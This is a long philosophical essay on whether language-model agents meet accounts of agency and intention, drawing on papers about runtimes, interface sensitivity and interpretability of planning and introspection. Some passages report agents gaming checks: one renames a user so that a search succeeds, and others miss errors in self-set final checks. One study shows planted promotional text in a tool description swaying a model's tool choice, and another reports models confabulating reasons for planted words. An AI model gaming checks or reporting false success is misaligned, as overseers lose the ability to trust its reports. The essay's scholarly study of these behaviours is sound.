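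Pollon would replace Burge's idea with movement towards the best overall place. *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean, swims up and down each day, and its position is a compromise between competing needs. Pollon's account is easier to test, since a biologist can change one need and see whether the animal moves. But it makes changing location the mark of basic agency, which fits *Daphnia* better than it fits a person writing an email.

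A robot vacuum cleaner that turns and drives to its charger is coordinating its whole body. But Burge ties the function of behaviour to survival and mating, so the robot does not qualify as an agent on his account. It would come close if functions given by a designer also counted.

### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not agents in this sense. A model fails the individuality condition because people build, run and repair it, and its own activity neither produces nor sustains it. They also find it hard to say whether the system would be the model, the text passing through it or the hardware. The model fails the normativity condition because engineers define the error that training reduces, and because the model's continued existence does not depend on whether an answer succeeds.

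A model partly meets the condition of being the source of its own activity. It waits for a prompt and then continues passively from it. But each output becomes part of the next input, and when engineers add memory, planning and tools, the system can change the conditions that shape its later behavior.

DQN does slightly better. Facal reports that Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher at Humboldt University, applied very similar conditions to reinforcement learning at the May symposium. She found rudimentary forms of all three, although designers set the system's goals and its architecture fixes its boundary. She also discussed *empowerment*, a measure of how much control a system has over its environment. Building a system to increase its empowerment would strengthen the case that it is the source of its exchanges, but would also shift attention from its goals to control for its own sake.

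Barandiaran and Almendros use *operation* for a sequence of events whose function, relative to some end state, is defined from outside. An *action* is defined from within, by the agent that performs it. They call something a *task* if a machine can carry it out as an operation and a person can do it as an action. Cancelling the Thursday meeting is a task that Ruth performed as an action and the email system performed as an operation.

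This vocabulary lets two people agree that the system completed the task while disagreeing about whether it acted. It is not evidence for either view, because the three conditions determine where the line between operations and actions falls.

### What later systems have changed

Several of the technical claims in *Transforming Agency* describe systems that engineers have since improved.

- **No memory.** The runtime's stored notes make up for much of this. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They say that he uses these to regain the agency he lost. If notes can do that for him, a lack of built-in memory can't be what disqualifies the email system.
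- **Purely reactive.** Agents now work through long series of steps after one request, or start on a schedule. A bacterium also responds to what reaches it from outside, so responding to inputs is no bar to agency on this account.
- **Weak at agent tasks.** Barandiaran and Almendros warn that errors accumulate when no person is there to catch them. If each step of a task succeeds 98 per cent of the time and one uncorrected error ruins the result, a task of 50 steps succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. Agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also often notice and correct their own mistakes without a prompt, which Barandiaran and Almendros said a language model never does.

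These changes strengthen the case that such systems are the source of their exchanges, but they do little to show that the systems meet the other two conditions. An agent that works all day without an error still does nothing to produce or repair itself, and cancelling the wrong meeting would leave it no worse off. Barandiaran and Almendros treat performance as an open empirical question and base their verdict on the conditions.

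One of their claims could stop being true even if the model performed no better. People strengthen a habit by using it, but a model with fixed weights is the same after a million emails as after one. If engineers let the model keep learning from its own activity, its actions would affect what it became. That wouldn't be enough to make it an agent on this account, but it would remove one of the clearest differences between the model and Ruth.

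### Jaeger on imitation

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and argues that no algorithm can be an agent, even in a robot. He starts from *autopoiesis*, the process by which a system continually makes itself. A cell makes proteins, fats and other large molecules, which work only in a regulated chemical environment inside the cell. The cell maintains that environment by moving substances across its membrane, and it also makes the membrane and its transport proteins. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by drawing in fuel and air, but it doesn't build structures that channel its energy into building more such structures.

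In Jaeger's view, a cell has goals of its own because its first goal is to maintain itself, and nobody assigned it that goal. An algorithm always works towards a goal that some agent gave it, even if only indirectly.

Jaeger accepts that a computer can simulate self-production. Researchers have known for decades how to create self-reproducing patterns in grid-based simulations like the Game of Life. But he denies that such a simulation would be an agent, mainly because computers keep software and hardware separate. A program can move to another machine, and the machine doesn't depend on which program it runs. In a living cell, the equivalents of software and hardware depend on each other. Genes specify the enzymes that read genes, but those enzymes work only after they fold in the right chemical surroundings, which the genes don't specify.

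This difference explains why a simulated cell doesn't manufacture anything, but it is less clear why it should prevent a system from acting. The email system sends real messages to five real people. If a surgeon could one day move Ruth's memories and habits into another body, we would hardly conclude that she had never done anything in the first one.

Jaeger also holds that organisms behave in ways nobody could foresee, even in principle, and that physics and chemistry cannot fully account for them. *Biological agency*, a critique of work on agency in evolutionary biology, argues that the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain organisms' goal-directed activity is theoretically unsound. The three conditions do not depend on this claim, because a biologist could explain every reaction in the bacterium and still agree that it maintains itself.

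Jaeger's forecasts about intelligence have fared worse. He wrote in 2023 that there had been very little progress on common sense since the 1950s, but Barandiaran and Almendros list several tests of common-sense reasoning that language models have since passed. This doesn't undermine his argument about agency, which depends on how algorithms are organised rather than how well they perform.

### Whether the account defines agency as life

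The only system in the table that qualifies as an agent is alive, and so are nearly all the examples that the account's defenders use. A critic may suspect that the account defines life and calls it agency. If so, "language models are not agents" would only mean that language models are not alive, which is already widely accepted.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. A living thing acts when circumstances require it to regulate its exchanges with its environment, and a system not based on metabolism could do the same. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that some groups of people, and some combinations of a person and a device, already meet the conditions for agency. They are not alive as wholes, but they depend on their living members to meet those conditions. She suggests that an artificial system that met them unaided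 would function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

The reply successfully defends the definition, but it also weakens the verdict on AI, because defenders of the biological account can no longer object that the email system isn't made of cells. They have to show that it lacks the right organisation and that acting requires that organisation.

### Why fragility should matter

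Defenders answer the second part by pointing to fragility. Unlike a stone, an organism constantly runs down and lasts only if it acts, so there is something it needs to do, and it can fail. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, see agency in general as driven by this kind of tension. For example, an animal moves to find food, but moving uses energy and makes it hungry again. They extend the idea to conversation, where people manage the risk that their dealings with each other will go wrong. On this view, Ruth apologises because five people may be annoyed with her. The email system can produce the same two lines, but it has no relationship to repair. Birhane and McGann argue that language models lack this fragility and that their current design is probably incompatible with it.

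Self-maintenance is a good explanation of how anything came to matter to anyone, but there are problems with making it a condition on acting. Suppose a doctor gave Ruth a body that never aged, tired or needed food. She could still cancel the meeting. A defender can say that she would still have friendships and a reputation to maintain. But she could also turn the page of a novel to find out who the murderer is, and it is hard to see what part of her would deteriorate if she didn't. People also knowingly act against their own survival. A hunger striker who refuses food for a cause is acting just as clearly as someone who eats.

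Fragility may therefore explain where goals first came from without being part of what it is to pursue one. Defenders of the biological account who disagree need to explain what the invulnerable Ruth is doing when she turns the page, if she isn't acting.

### Machines that keep themselves going

A robot vacuum cleaner already manages its energy, in that it drives to its charger when its battery runs low. That is a long way from self-production. If the battery goes flat, the robot can sit in a cupboard for a year and then work as before, whereas most organisms that stop maintaining themselves die. (Some bacteria can survive for long periods as dormant spores, so the contrast isn't perfect.)

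A robot that gathered its own power, made replacements for its worn parts, and repaired the machinery that makes them would fall apart if it stopped. It could still count as an agent even though people built it and it depends on materials from elsewhere. Parents produce children, every animal depends on food it didn't make, and the definition explicitly allows a system to depend on its environment. A better objection is that engineers would have programmed the robot to look after itself, so its norms would still come from them. Jeff Sebo warned the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than people, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing. If the robot's rules for repair changed with its body's needs, it would be hard to argue that they merely reflected its designers' wishes.

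Researchers have made parts of such a system. Barandiaran and colleagues reported in 2009 that most models showed either how a chemical individual could form or how a robot's sensing and movement could work together, but did not connect the two. A few had begun to do both, including simulations of simple cells and experiments with self-propelled oil droplets. Researchers have since applied the three conditions to a computer model in which patterns of sensing and movement maintain themselves, as habits do. None of these systems comes close to the imagined robot, and language-model agents, though competent, were not designed to be one.

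The account's defenders would disagree about whether the robot is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept that it is if it met their conditions. Jaeger would deny it if the robot ran on an ordinary computer, because its program could still be copied to another machine. He would then have to explain why it matters that the program can be copied when the robot, like the bacterium, keeps itself in existence by what it does.

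## Which part of an AI system acts

Every account of agency assumes that there is one bounded thing to judge. The boundary of a language-model agent is much less clear than that of a bacterium, which makes its own membrane. In the email system, the agent could be at least four things: the trained network, one running conversation with it, the network together with its runtime, or all of that plus the manager who typed the request. Abel and colleagues think an observer always has to choose the boundary. Even if so, some choices are easier to defend than others.

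The claim that the trained network alone is the agent is hard to defend, because the network is a file of weights that may serve thousands of people at once. If a buyer and a seller each used a system built on the same network to haggle over a van, the network would be bargaining against itself. A single conversation is a better candidate because it contains the request and the results so far. But a runtime can summarise a long conversation and start a new one from the summary, and the system will continue the same task, such as cancelling a meeting.

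Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, draw a much wider boundary. They attribute any result to a system with four parts: the model, the "harness" (or runtime), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates the task. This is sensible for explaining a result, because changing any part can change it. But the boundary is too wide for an agent. If the environment includes Priya's inbox, her inbox is part of the agent that writes to her, and nothing is left outside the agent for it to act on.

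### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the email system has already read the calendar and found the five invitees. The table lists the steps in the tool call that sends the apology. It takes the sequence in Wolfe's *AI Agents from First Principles* and adds the preparation of the input and the checks a careful engineer would include.

| Step | What settles the outcome | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
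| The runtime assembles the input from the request, the tool descriptions and the calendar entry | The runtime's code, which may drop older text to save space | A failure to load the calendar entry |
| The network outputs text that names the email tool, five addresses and a message | The weights and the input, often with a random draw for each token | The network could output a question to the manager instead |
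| The runtime parses the text | Fixed rules about format | A missing bracket |
| The runtime checks the call | Permissions that people set earlier | A ban on outside addresses, or a manager who withholds approval |
| The runtime passes the message to the mail server | The server's software | A server fault |
| The runtime adds "sent to 5 recipients" to the network's input | The runtime's code | A limit on the number of steps |

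The network determines who gets an email and what it says, but the email doesn't go out until the runtime contacts the mail server. That doesn't make the runtime the only part that acts, because being able to stop an action is different from performing it. If Ruth's company has software that can block emails to outside addresses, and it lets her apology through, she is still the one who sent it. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating every human intervention as evidence that a system is not agentic, and against treating a takeover button as proof that anyone has effective control.

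Some of what determines a tool call is present in the network before it outputs any text. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple probe of the network's internal activity could detect whether a task needed a tool. When the researchers used the probe's result to insert a sentence at the start of the model's output, tool calls fell by 38 per cent and accuracy by only 1.7 per cent. So the network had information about whether it needed a tool but did not make full use of it. This does not show that the network had already decided whether to call one.

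### Prediction and control

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this division of labour with the way brains work. Nervous systems evolved to control behaviour, and prediction developed because it improved control. A language model first learns to predict text, and engineers then give it control by surrounding it with a runtime, which is software that handles memory, permissions, retries and stopping. The paper calls the boundary between the learned network and this software the Cartesian cut. The name alludes to Descartes, who separated mind from body, but the paper makes no claim about minds.

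When Ruth reaches for her trackpad, several layers of her nervous system work together:

- Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep her upright and breathing, and correct errors with fast reflexes.
- Loops through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select one action from several that compete.
- The cerebellum helps to predict the effects of a movement and to correct for delay and noise.
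- Chemical signals that spread widely through the brain adjust motivation and the rate of learning.
- The cortex makes flexible predictions that influence the older circuits without replacing them.

These layers exchange signals constantly, and each has its own internal state. A neuron in Ruth's spinal cord can help regulate a muscle without any information about whom she is writing to. In a language-model agent, the network and the runtime can exchange information only as text or some similar code. If the network's internal activity reflects a doubt about Priya's address, the runtime can't respond to it unless the network outputs it as text or an engineer builds a special channel for it.

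The order of training matters less than the contrast with evolution might suggest. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* accepts that a network trained entirely by reinforcement learning would have the same cut if a separate runtime still controlled its memory and permissions. The cut also has advantages, since engineers can log every call and restrict the tools, and the network starts with extensive knowledge that people recorded while doing similar tasks.

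### How much the interface matters

One drawback of the cut is that small changes to the interface can alter behaviour. The paper cites two older studies for this. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed details of prompts, such as capital letters and the punctuation after a label, without changing their meaning. They compared ten formats for each of 53 tasks, and the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 points of accuracy. For one model, LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76 points. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance could fall by more than 20 per cent when that document was in the middle. At worst, the model scored below the 56.1 per cent it got with no documents.

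Those models are now old, and the scoring probably exaggerated some of the effects. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven later models and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that rely on the probabilities a model assigns to answers, or that reject correct answers in unexpected words. Sclar and colleagues used a probability-based method for their main results. *Brittlebench* (2026) still finds sensitivity in frontier models, but it reports that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a test of general knowledge by only about 2 per cent, and they might lower a person's score as much.

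Choices between tools can be more fragile than answers to questions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered GPT-4.1 two tools that were identical except for a number in the name. It correctly used the first in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent. This preference is fairly harmless, as a person with two identical pens may also always take the nearer one. But when the researchers added a sentence calling one tool the most effective for its purpose and recommending its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used it more than seven times as often as the other. Advertising sways people too, though few would believe an unsupported label this readily.

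Replacing the whole runtime can greatly affect even recent models. The table compares the same model in two runtimes, using results from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), *PolyWorkBench* (2026), *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) and Yao, Tan and colleagues' *Harness-Bench* (2026).

| Source | Model | Measure | Better runtime | Worse runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
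| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Coding tasks solved | 68% | 34% |
| *PolyWorkBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Success rate on long multilingual tasks | 92.3% | 69.8% |
| *The Harness Is the Model* | qwen3.8-flash-next | Cases that complied with banking rules | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mean score on work tasks, out of 100 | 73.1 | 66.5 |

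Some models perform much more consistently across runtimes. In *PolyWorkBench*, GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one percentage point. Yao and colleagues found that stronger models' average scores generally varied less, although the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in full still varied by about nine points. The banking result is the most relevant to agency because people usually attribute rule-following to an agent's character. In that case, the better runtime added a reviewer, and the worse one made the bank's policy available only through search.

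These results don't establish that the runtime is part of the agent. A surgeon does worse with a blunt scalpel, but the scalpel isn't part of the surgeon. A better reason to include the runtime is that it often determines what the network remembers and when it stops, whereas a scalpel determines neither for a surgeon.

Developers can move this work across the cut, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* distinguishes three types of design by where they put it:

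- **Bounded services** leave control with people. The system drafts the apology, and the manager decides whether to send it. It can still influence the manager through bad or persuasive advice.
- **Cartesian agents** divide control between a network and a runtime, as the email system does. They are quick to build and easy to monitor, but they are sensitive to the interface.
- **Integrated agents** learn for themselves what to remember, when to seek information and when to stop. They may cope better with disturbances, but they are harder to inspect and restrain.

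In a bounded service, the manager is clearly the one who cancels the meeting. In an integrated agent, the network does most of what a runtime does now, so the network would be a stronger candidate for the agent. The paper predicts that systems will become more integrated as developers train networks on whole tasks with tools. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a training method of this kind that improved a model by 22.6 points in a runtime called Codex but by only 0.6 points in the model's own runtime, perhaps because the model already suited that runtime.

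### The smallest thing the system does

Ruth cancelled the meeting by sending an email, sent the email by clicking a button, and clicked the button by moving her finger. If she didn't move her finger by doing something else, moving it was a *basic action*. The usual argument for basic actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that without them Ruth would have to do infinitely many things before she could do anything. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

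Philosophers distinguish three senses of "basic". An action is causally basic if no other action causes it, teleologically basic if the agent does not use another action as a means to it, and basic in the know-how sense if the agent's knowledge of how to do it does not depend on knowing how to do another action. A baseball pitcher moves his hand to pitch, so the pitch is not teleologically basic. But he may be unable to move his hand in exactly that way except by pitching, which would make the pitch basic in the know-how sense.

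If the agent in the email system is the network in one conversation, the best candidate for a basic action is a tool call, because that is the smallest output the runtime will carry out. A token is smaller, but a single token is rarely a step towards cancelling a meeting, and half a tool call does nothing. A tool call is more like the pitch, since the network can produce the whole call reliably without having a separate skill of producing its fifth token. The sent email is a further consequence that depends on the runtime, just as Davidson thought that whatever follows from our bodily movements depends on nature.

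If the agent includes the runtime, the tool call is an internal event, like a nerve signal on its way to Ruth's finger. The system's basic action is then passing the message to the mail server. Some philosophers think that basic actions are attempts, because someone can try to move a finger without realising that it is paralysed. A call that the runtime blocks looks like a failed attempt of this kind if the agent excludes the runtime, but more like an impulse that Ruth suppresses if the agent includes it.

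Michael Thompson denies that any action is basic in the teleological sense. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone across a yard also intentionally pushes it halfway, and a quarter of the way, and so on without end. This argument works less well for software, because emailing five people divides into smaller jobs only down to single tokens. Douglas Lavin argues that if a basic action consists of events the agent doesn't perform, the agent is alienated from her own action. A tool call does consist of such events, assuming the system doesn't perform each token. But Ruth doesn't perform the contractions of her muscle fibres either, so anyone who uses Lavin's argument against the email system has to explain why it doesn't also apply to her.

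### Feedback from a hand and from a line of text

While Ruth's finger moves, signals from her muscles, joints and skin reach her nervous system, which corrects the movement before it ends. The email system receives only text, and only after a call is over. But once Ruth has clicked "send", she can't steer the message either, and she too learns from text, a line on her screen, that it has gone. Ruth and the system differ much more in how they control a movement than in how they use email.

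Poorer feedback makes control worse, but it needn't remove agency. If Ruth's hands are numb with cold, she has to watch the keys to know what she is typing. She makes more mistakes, but she still types the apology herself.

Another weakness of text reports is that a system may satisfy a check without achieving what somebody wanted. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find a particular user, so it gave another user that person's name. A search for the name would then have succeeded. Yao and colleagues describe a less blatant case, in which a system had to collect a revised CV and a declaration that was still valid. It downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It then checked the files it had selected and found no errors, because the check did not cover what it had left out.

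*Finding the Right Fit* reports the same pattern more generally. Agents repaired errors when the runtime returned a usable signal, but they often missed real errors in final checks against criteria they had made up themselves. Zhu and Cai therefore want someone to compare the state of the world with the original request, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. The same advice would help Ruth, who knows from the click that she pressed the button but not whether Priya knows that the meeting is off.

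### Whether a body closes the gap

A robot can have much richer feedback than an email system, depending on how engineers connect its body to the network. Suppose two robots each have to stick a notice about the cancelled meeting on the meeting room door. In the first, a language model calls a ready-made skill, "attach notice", and then receives a report. In the second, a *vision-language-action model* repeatedly takes in camera images and the instruction and outputs motor commands as the arm moves. If someone opens the door, the second robot's network can redirect the arm at once, while the first robot's network may get no information about the problem until it receives the text "failed".

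The first robot has a body but keeps the cut. A proposal that Anthropic previewed in August 2026 also keeps it. According to Zhu and Cai, the proposal would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device through a common layer of driver software. The second robot comes closer to the integrated design. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from 2025, among the models that connect images and instructions directly to motor control across many tasks, but adds that such systems still need a great deal of data and engineering.

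Zhu and Cai, who reviewed evidence available up to the end of August 2026, conclude that robots have been shown to do tasks within limits, but not to work reliably without supervision in open environments. Sensor readings are uncertain, parts wear out, and a broken vase can't be reset like a simulation. These problems limit a robot's performance, but a robot that performs poorly can still be an agent. Their observation that a robot can move competently without keeping a long-term objective is more relevant here. The second robot might follow the moving door perfectly but have no way to take account of the news that the auditors have already booked their train.

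A body can therefore close much of the gap with humans in guiding movement, but it does not establish whether the movement serves an aim that the system can reconsider. Engineers can have a language model plan for a vision-language-action model, but if the two communicate in words, the plan must again pass through a narrow interface before it guides the hand.

### Notebooks, tools and institutions

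Human agency also extends to things outside the body. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook and looks up the address of a museum there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. The email system's file of notes could likewise be part of the system.

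Ruth depends on institutions as well. Her email cancels the meeting only because her manager has the authority to cancel it and has given her some of that authority. If a stranger sent the same two lines, the meeting would still be on. Zhu and Cai similarly point out that an AI model can reason well without having any authority to act.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that a runtime can take over functions closer to the centre of cognition than Otto's notebook does, such as parts of memory, the selection of actions and the connection to the senses. Otto keeps facts in his notebook, but he still chooses where to go. He could also act without it, though he would forget things, whereas a network can do nothing without software to run it. Even producing a second token requires a program that adds the first one to the input. This makes the runtime less like a notebook and more like part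 of a nervous system, which supports treating the network and runtime together as the candidate agent.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions that partly answer the worry that the boundary will keep expanding until it includes the mail server and the manager. An outside resource must be reliably available and easy to consult, and its user must trust it more or less automatically. The email system's notes can meet these conditions, but the manager usually doesn't, because she may be unavailable and has aims of her own.

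*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* goes further, arguing that a whole system of models, tools and people may meet the requirements for "functional agency" better than any of its parts. Those requirements are the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for, generating actions towards an objective, and representing how those actions lead to outcomes. Treating the whole system as an agent does not rule out treating a part of it as one too. When Ruth cancels a meeting on her company's behalf, both she and the company have cancelled it.

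It is harder to say which agent acted when a part is replaced. Suppose engineers swap the email system's network for a different one after it has sent two of the five emails, and the new network reads the notes and writes to the other three people. If the agent is the runtime with whatever network it currently contains, one agent wrote to all five people. But if Ruth fell ill and a colleague finished the job from her notes, two people would have done it. The comparison with the colleague is better if the new network would make different choices, such as stopping to ask about the auditors' train when the old one would have gone ahead. If both networks would have made all the same choices, the swap is more like replacing a worn part.

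## Whether language models have anything that works as an intention

The email system keeps its plan in a file of notes that an engineer can read and edit. It is harder to tell whether the network itself settles on anything before it outputs a word. Bratman's account of commitment and Anscombe's account of practical knowledge together suggest four requirements for an internal state that works as an intention:

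- It forms before the output it concerns.
- It causes that output, including the steps that prepare for it.
- It holds steady under distraction, although a good reason can still change it.
- The system has some access to it, so that its answers about what it meant depend on the state itself as well as on the text so far.

Ruth's plan to hold the new meeting on Monday meets all four conditions. It came before the room booking and led to it, it lasts through a phone call about something else, and she could tell a colleague which day she had chosen before she wrote it down anywhere.

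Researchers can test whether a language model has states that work as intentions by pausing it between two words, changing one part of its internal activity and letting it continue. For each token of its input, the model calculates long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and its calculations for later tokens draw on those for earlier ones. What it calculates at one token can therefore affect a much later word without appearing in the text in between.

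### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with planning, in which a model picks the rhyme first and chooses the earlier words to lead up to it.

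To find out which it was, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second, more readable network to approximate the model. It breaks the model's activity into 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the wording earlier in the line as well as the last word. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like" by activating features associated with comparisons. The researchers also activated a "green" feature from another poem at the line break, which made the model more likely to end the line with "green". Activating it at any other token had no effect. They then planted "rabbit" or "green" in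 a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word in 70 per cent of cases.

For the carrot couplet, this is strong evidence of a state that forms before the line and causes it. It is weaker evidence about how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their tools missed the rest or because the model was improvising. They also describe their published examples as success cases and say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The 70 per cent figure measures how often a planted word controls a line, which could happen even in a poem where the model would not have planned on its own.

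### Whether other models plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that reading a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show planning. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a researcher can easily predict its later outputs, but the task requires no plan. They require the internal state both to cause the later word (forward planning) and to make the model prepare for that word (backward planning).

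Choosing between "a" and "an" is a very small case of preparation. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to output "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the coming noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying those features by five made the models much better at it.

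The same models did less well on couplets. The researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. To see whether the models had prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers compared the words leading up to it with those in the original line. The new words led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models were heading for a rhyme but did not choose the earlier words to fit it, although the larger ones sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

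In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest with only a billion parameters. They altered each model's activity at a single token near the end of the first line of a couplet. One model would have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" as the second line, but after the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It supplied the new rhyme about as often as it supplied the original rhyme for unaltered lines, so the earlier words in the line had changed to fit the new rhyme.

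These results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of an intervention depends on where researchers make it. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by altering the model's activity at the last word of the first line. Altering it at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two model sizes, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this difference in 14 open models by replacing the activity at one token with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But replacing the activity there changed the rhyme in at most 7 per cent of lines in every model except Gemma-3-27B, where it changed the rhyme in 67 per cent. These rates are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

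The other models apparently kept going back to the last word of the first line. A poet whose first line ends in "fright" could do the same, looking back at that word when she needs a rhyme. She may well end her second line with "night" without having decided on it before she began the line. Altering a model's activity at "fright" may be more like changing the word on her page than changing her mind. It shows that the model uses the first line to guide the second, but not that it has formed a plan of its own in between.

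Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found a still weaker result in two small models, where planting a rhyme worked only at the last token of the prompt. In his main example, only the poem's final word was missing by then, so the model had nothing left to prepare. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the Claude result, but corrected the claim in July 2026 after further experiments showed that the line break had no causal effect in these models.

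At least two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, can choose a rhyme at the line break and act on it, while many others produce rhymes in a way that looks less like an intention. None of these experiments tested the much larger models that now run as agents. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may lead such models to plan more. In ordinary text training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict the noun. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, it has to continue from its mistake, so training may favour planning ahead.

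### Keeping to a goal

A model has to hold a planned rhyme for only about eight words. Over longer stretches, most of the evidence is behavioural. Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models use the abilities they have. They found that goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and that prompts urging a model to try harder changed it only moderately. This suggests that a model's level of effort is a stable trait. It is weaker evidence about whether the model keeps its goal, because a model that makes little effort, for example by measuring each block only once, may still be trying to build the tallest tower.

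Arghal and colleagues tested a language-model agent and found that its behaviour remained robust when they changed its surroundings without making the task easier or harder. The agent also handled goals that mattered only as a means to something else. But irrelevant cues that resembled a goal could influence its behaviour. An email system with the same weakness might start sending invitations because an old calendar entry says "Remember to invite everyone!"

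Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over long runs. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some extent, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. That tendency also makes steadiness harder to interpret, since a system that has sent forty apologies may send another to continue the pattern, even if nobody still needs one. A good test of commitment would therefore include a reason to stop, and would not count reconsidering the goal for that reason as drift.

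In all these tests, the goal also stayed in the agent's input or notes, so the steadiness may come from the text rather than from anything the network maintains internally. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) examined activity inside Claude models for something closer to holding a thought. He told the models to write out a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern of activity for that word was stronger than when he told them not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the pattern faded by the final layer, so it had almost no influence on the sentence.

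These models can therefore represent one thing while doing another. But the instruction was still in their input, and Lindsey suggests that ordinary mechanisms for looking back at earlier text may explain much of the effect. The models also had no later task involving aquariums, whereas an intention leads to further steps.

Consistent preferences would make it easier for a system to stick to a plan. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices came closer to fitting a single ranking. If such a model preferred A to B and B to C, it usually also preferred A to C. But a preference is not an intention, since someone can prefer an option without having decided to pursue it.

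### Asking a model whether it meant it

The most direct test of access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses a prefill, in which a user writes part of the model's answer. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then put in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it typically answered that the word was an accident.

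Next he repeated the exchange but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the reply. The visible text was identical. This time the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a story about why bread had come to mind.

He used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and compared the results with trials in which he added nothing or an unrelated concept. Adding "bread" only after the reply, while asking whether the model had meant it, did not have a similar effect. He also checked that the models could still copy the sentence, in case the added pattern had made them misread it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in disavowals, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one.

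The models' answers therefore depended partly on their internal state before the word appeared. It is less certain that this state was an intention. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier prediction of what would come next, but a model also predicts the next word when it reads somebody else's novel. When a model is producing its own reply, however, the program picks the next word from those predictions, so they guide the output. That fits Velleman's idea of an intention as a self-fulfilling belief.

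Access of this kind is unreliable. In another of Lindsey's experiments, he told models that he might plant a "thought" in their activity and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. (Production models did not report a planted thought in any of 100 trials without one.)

Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated this experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives the range of their results, which varied with the layer where they planted the concept.

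| Model | Noticed that something was there | Named it correctly |
|---|---|---|
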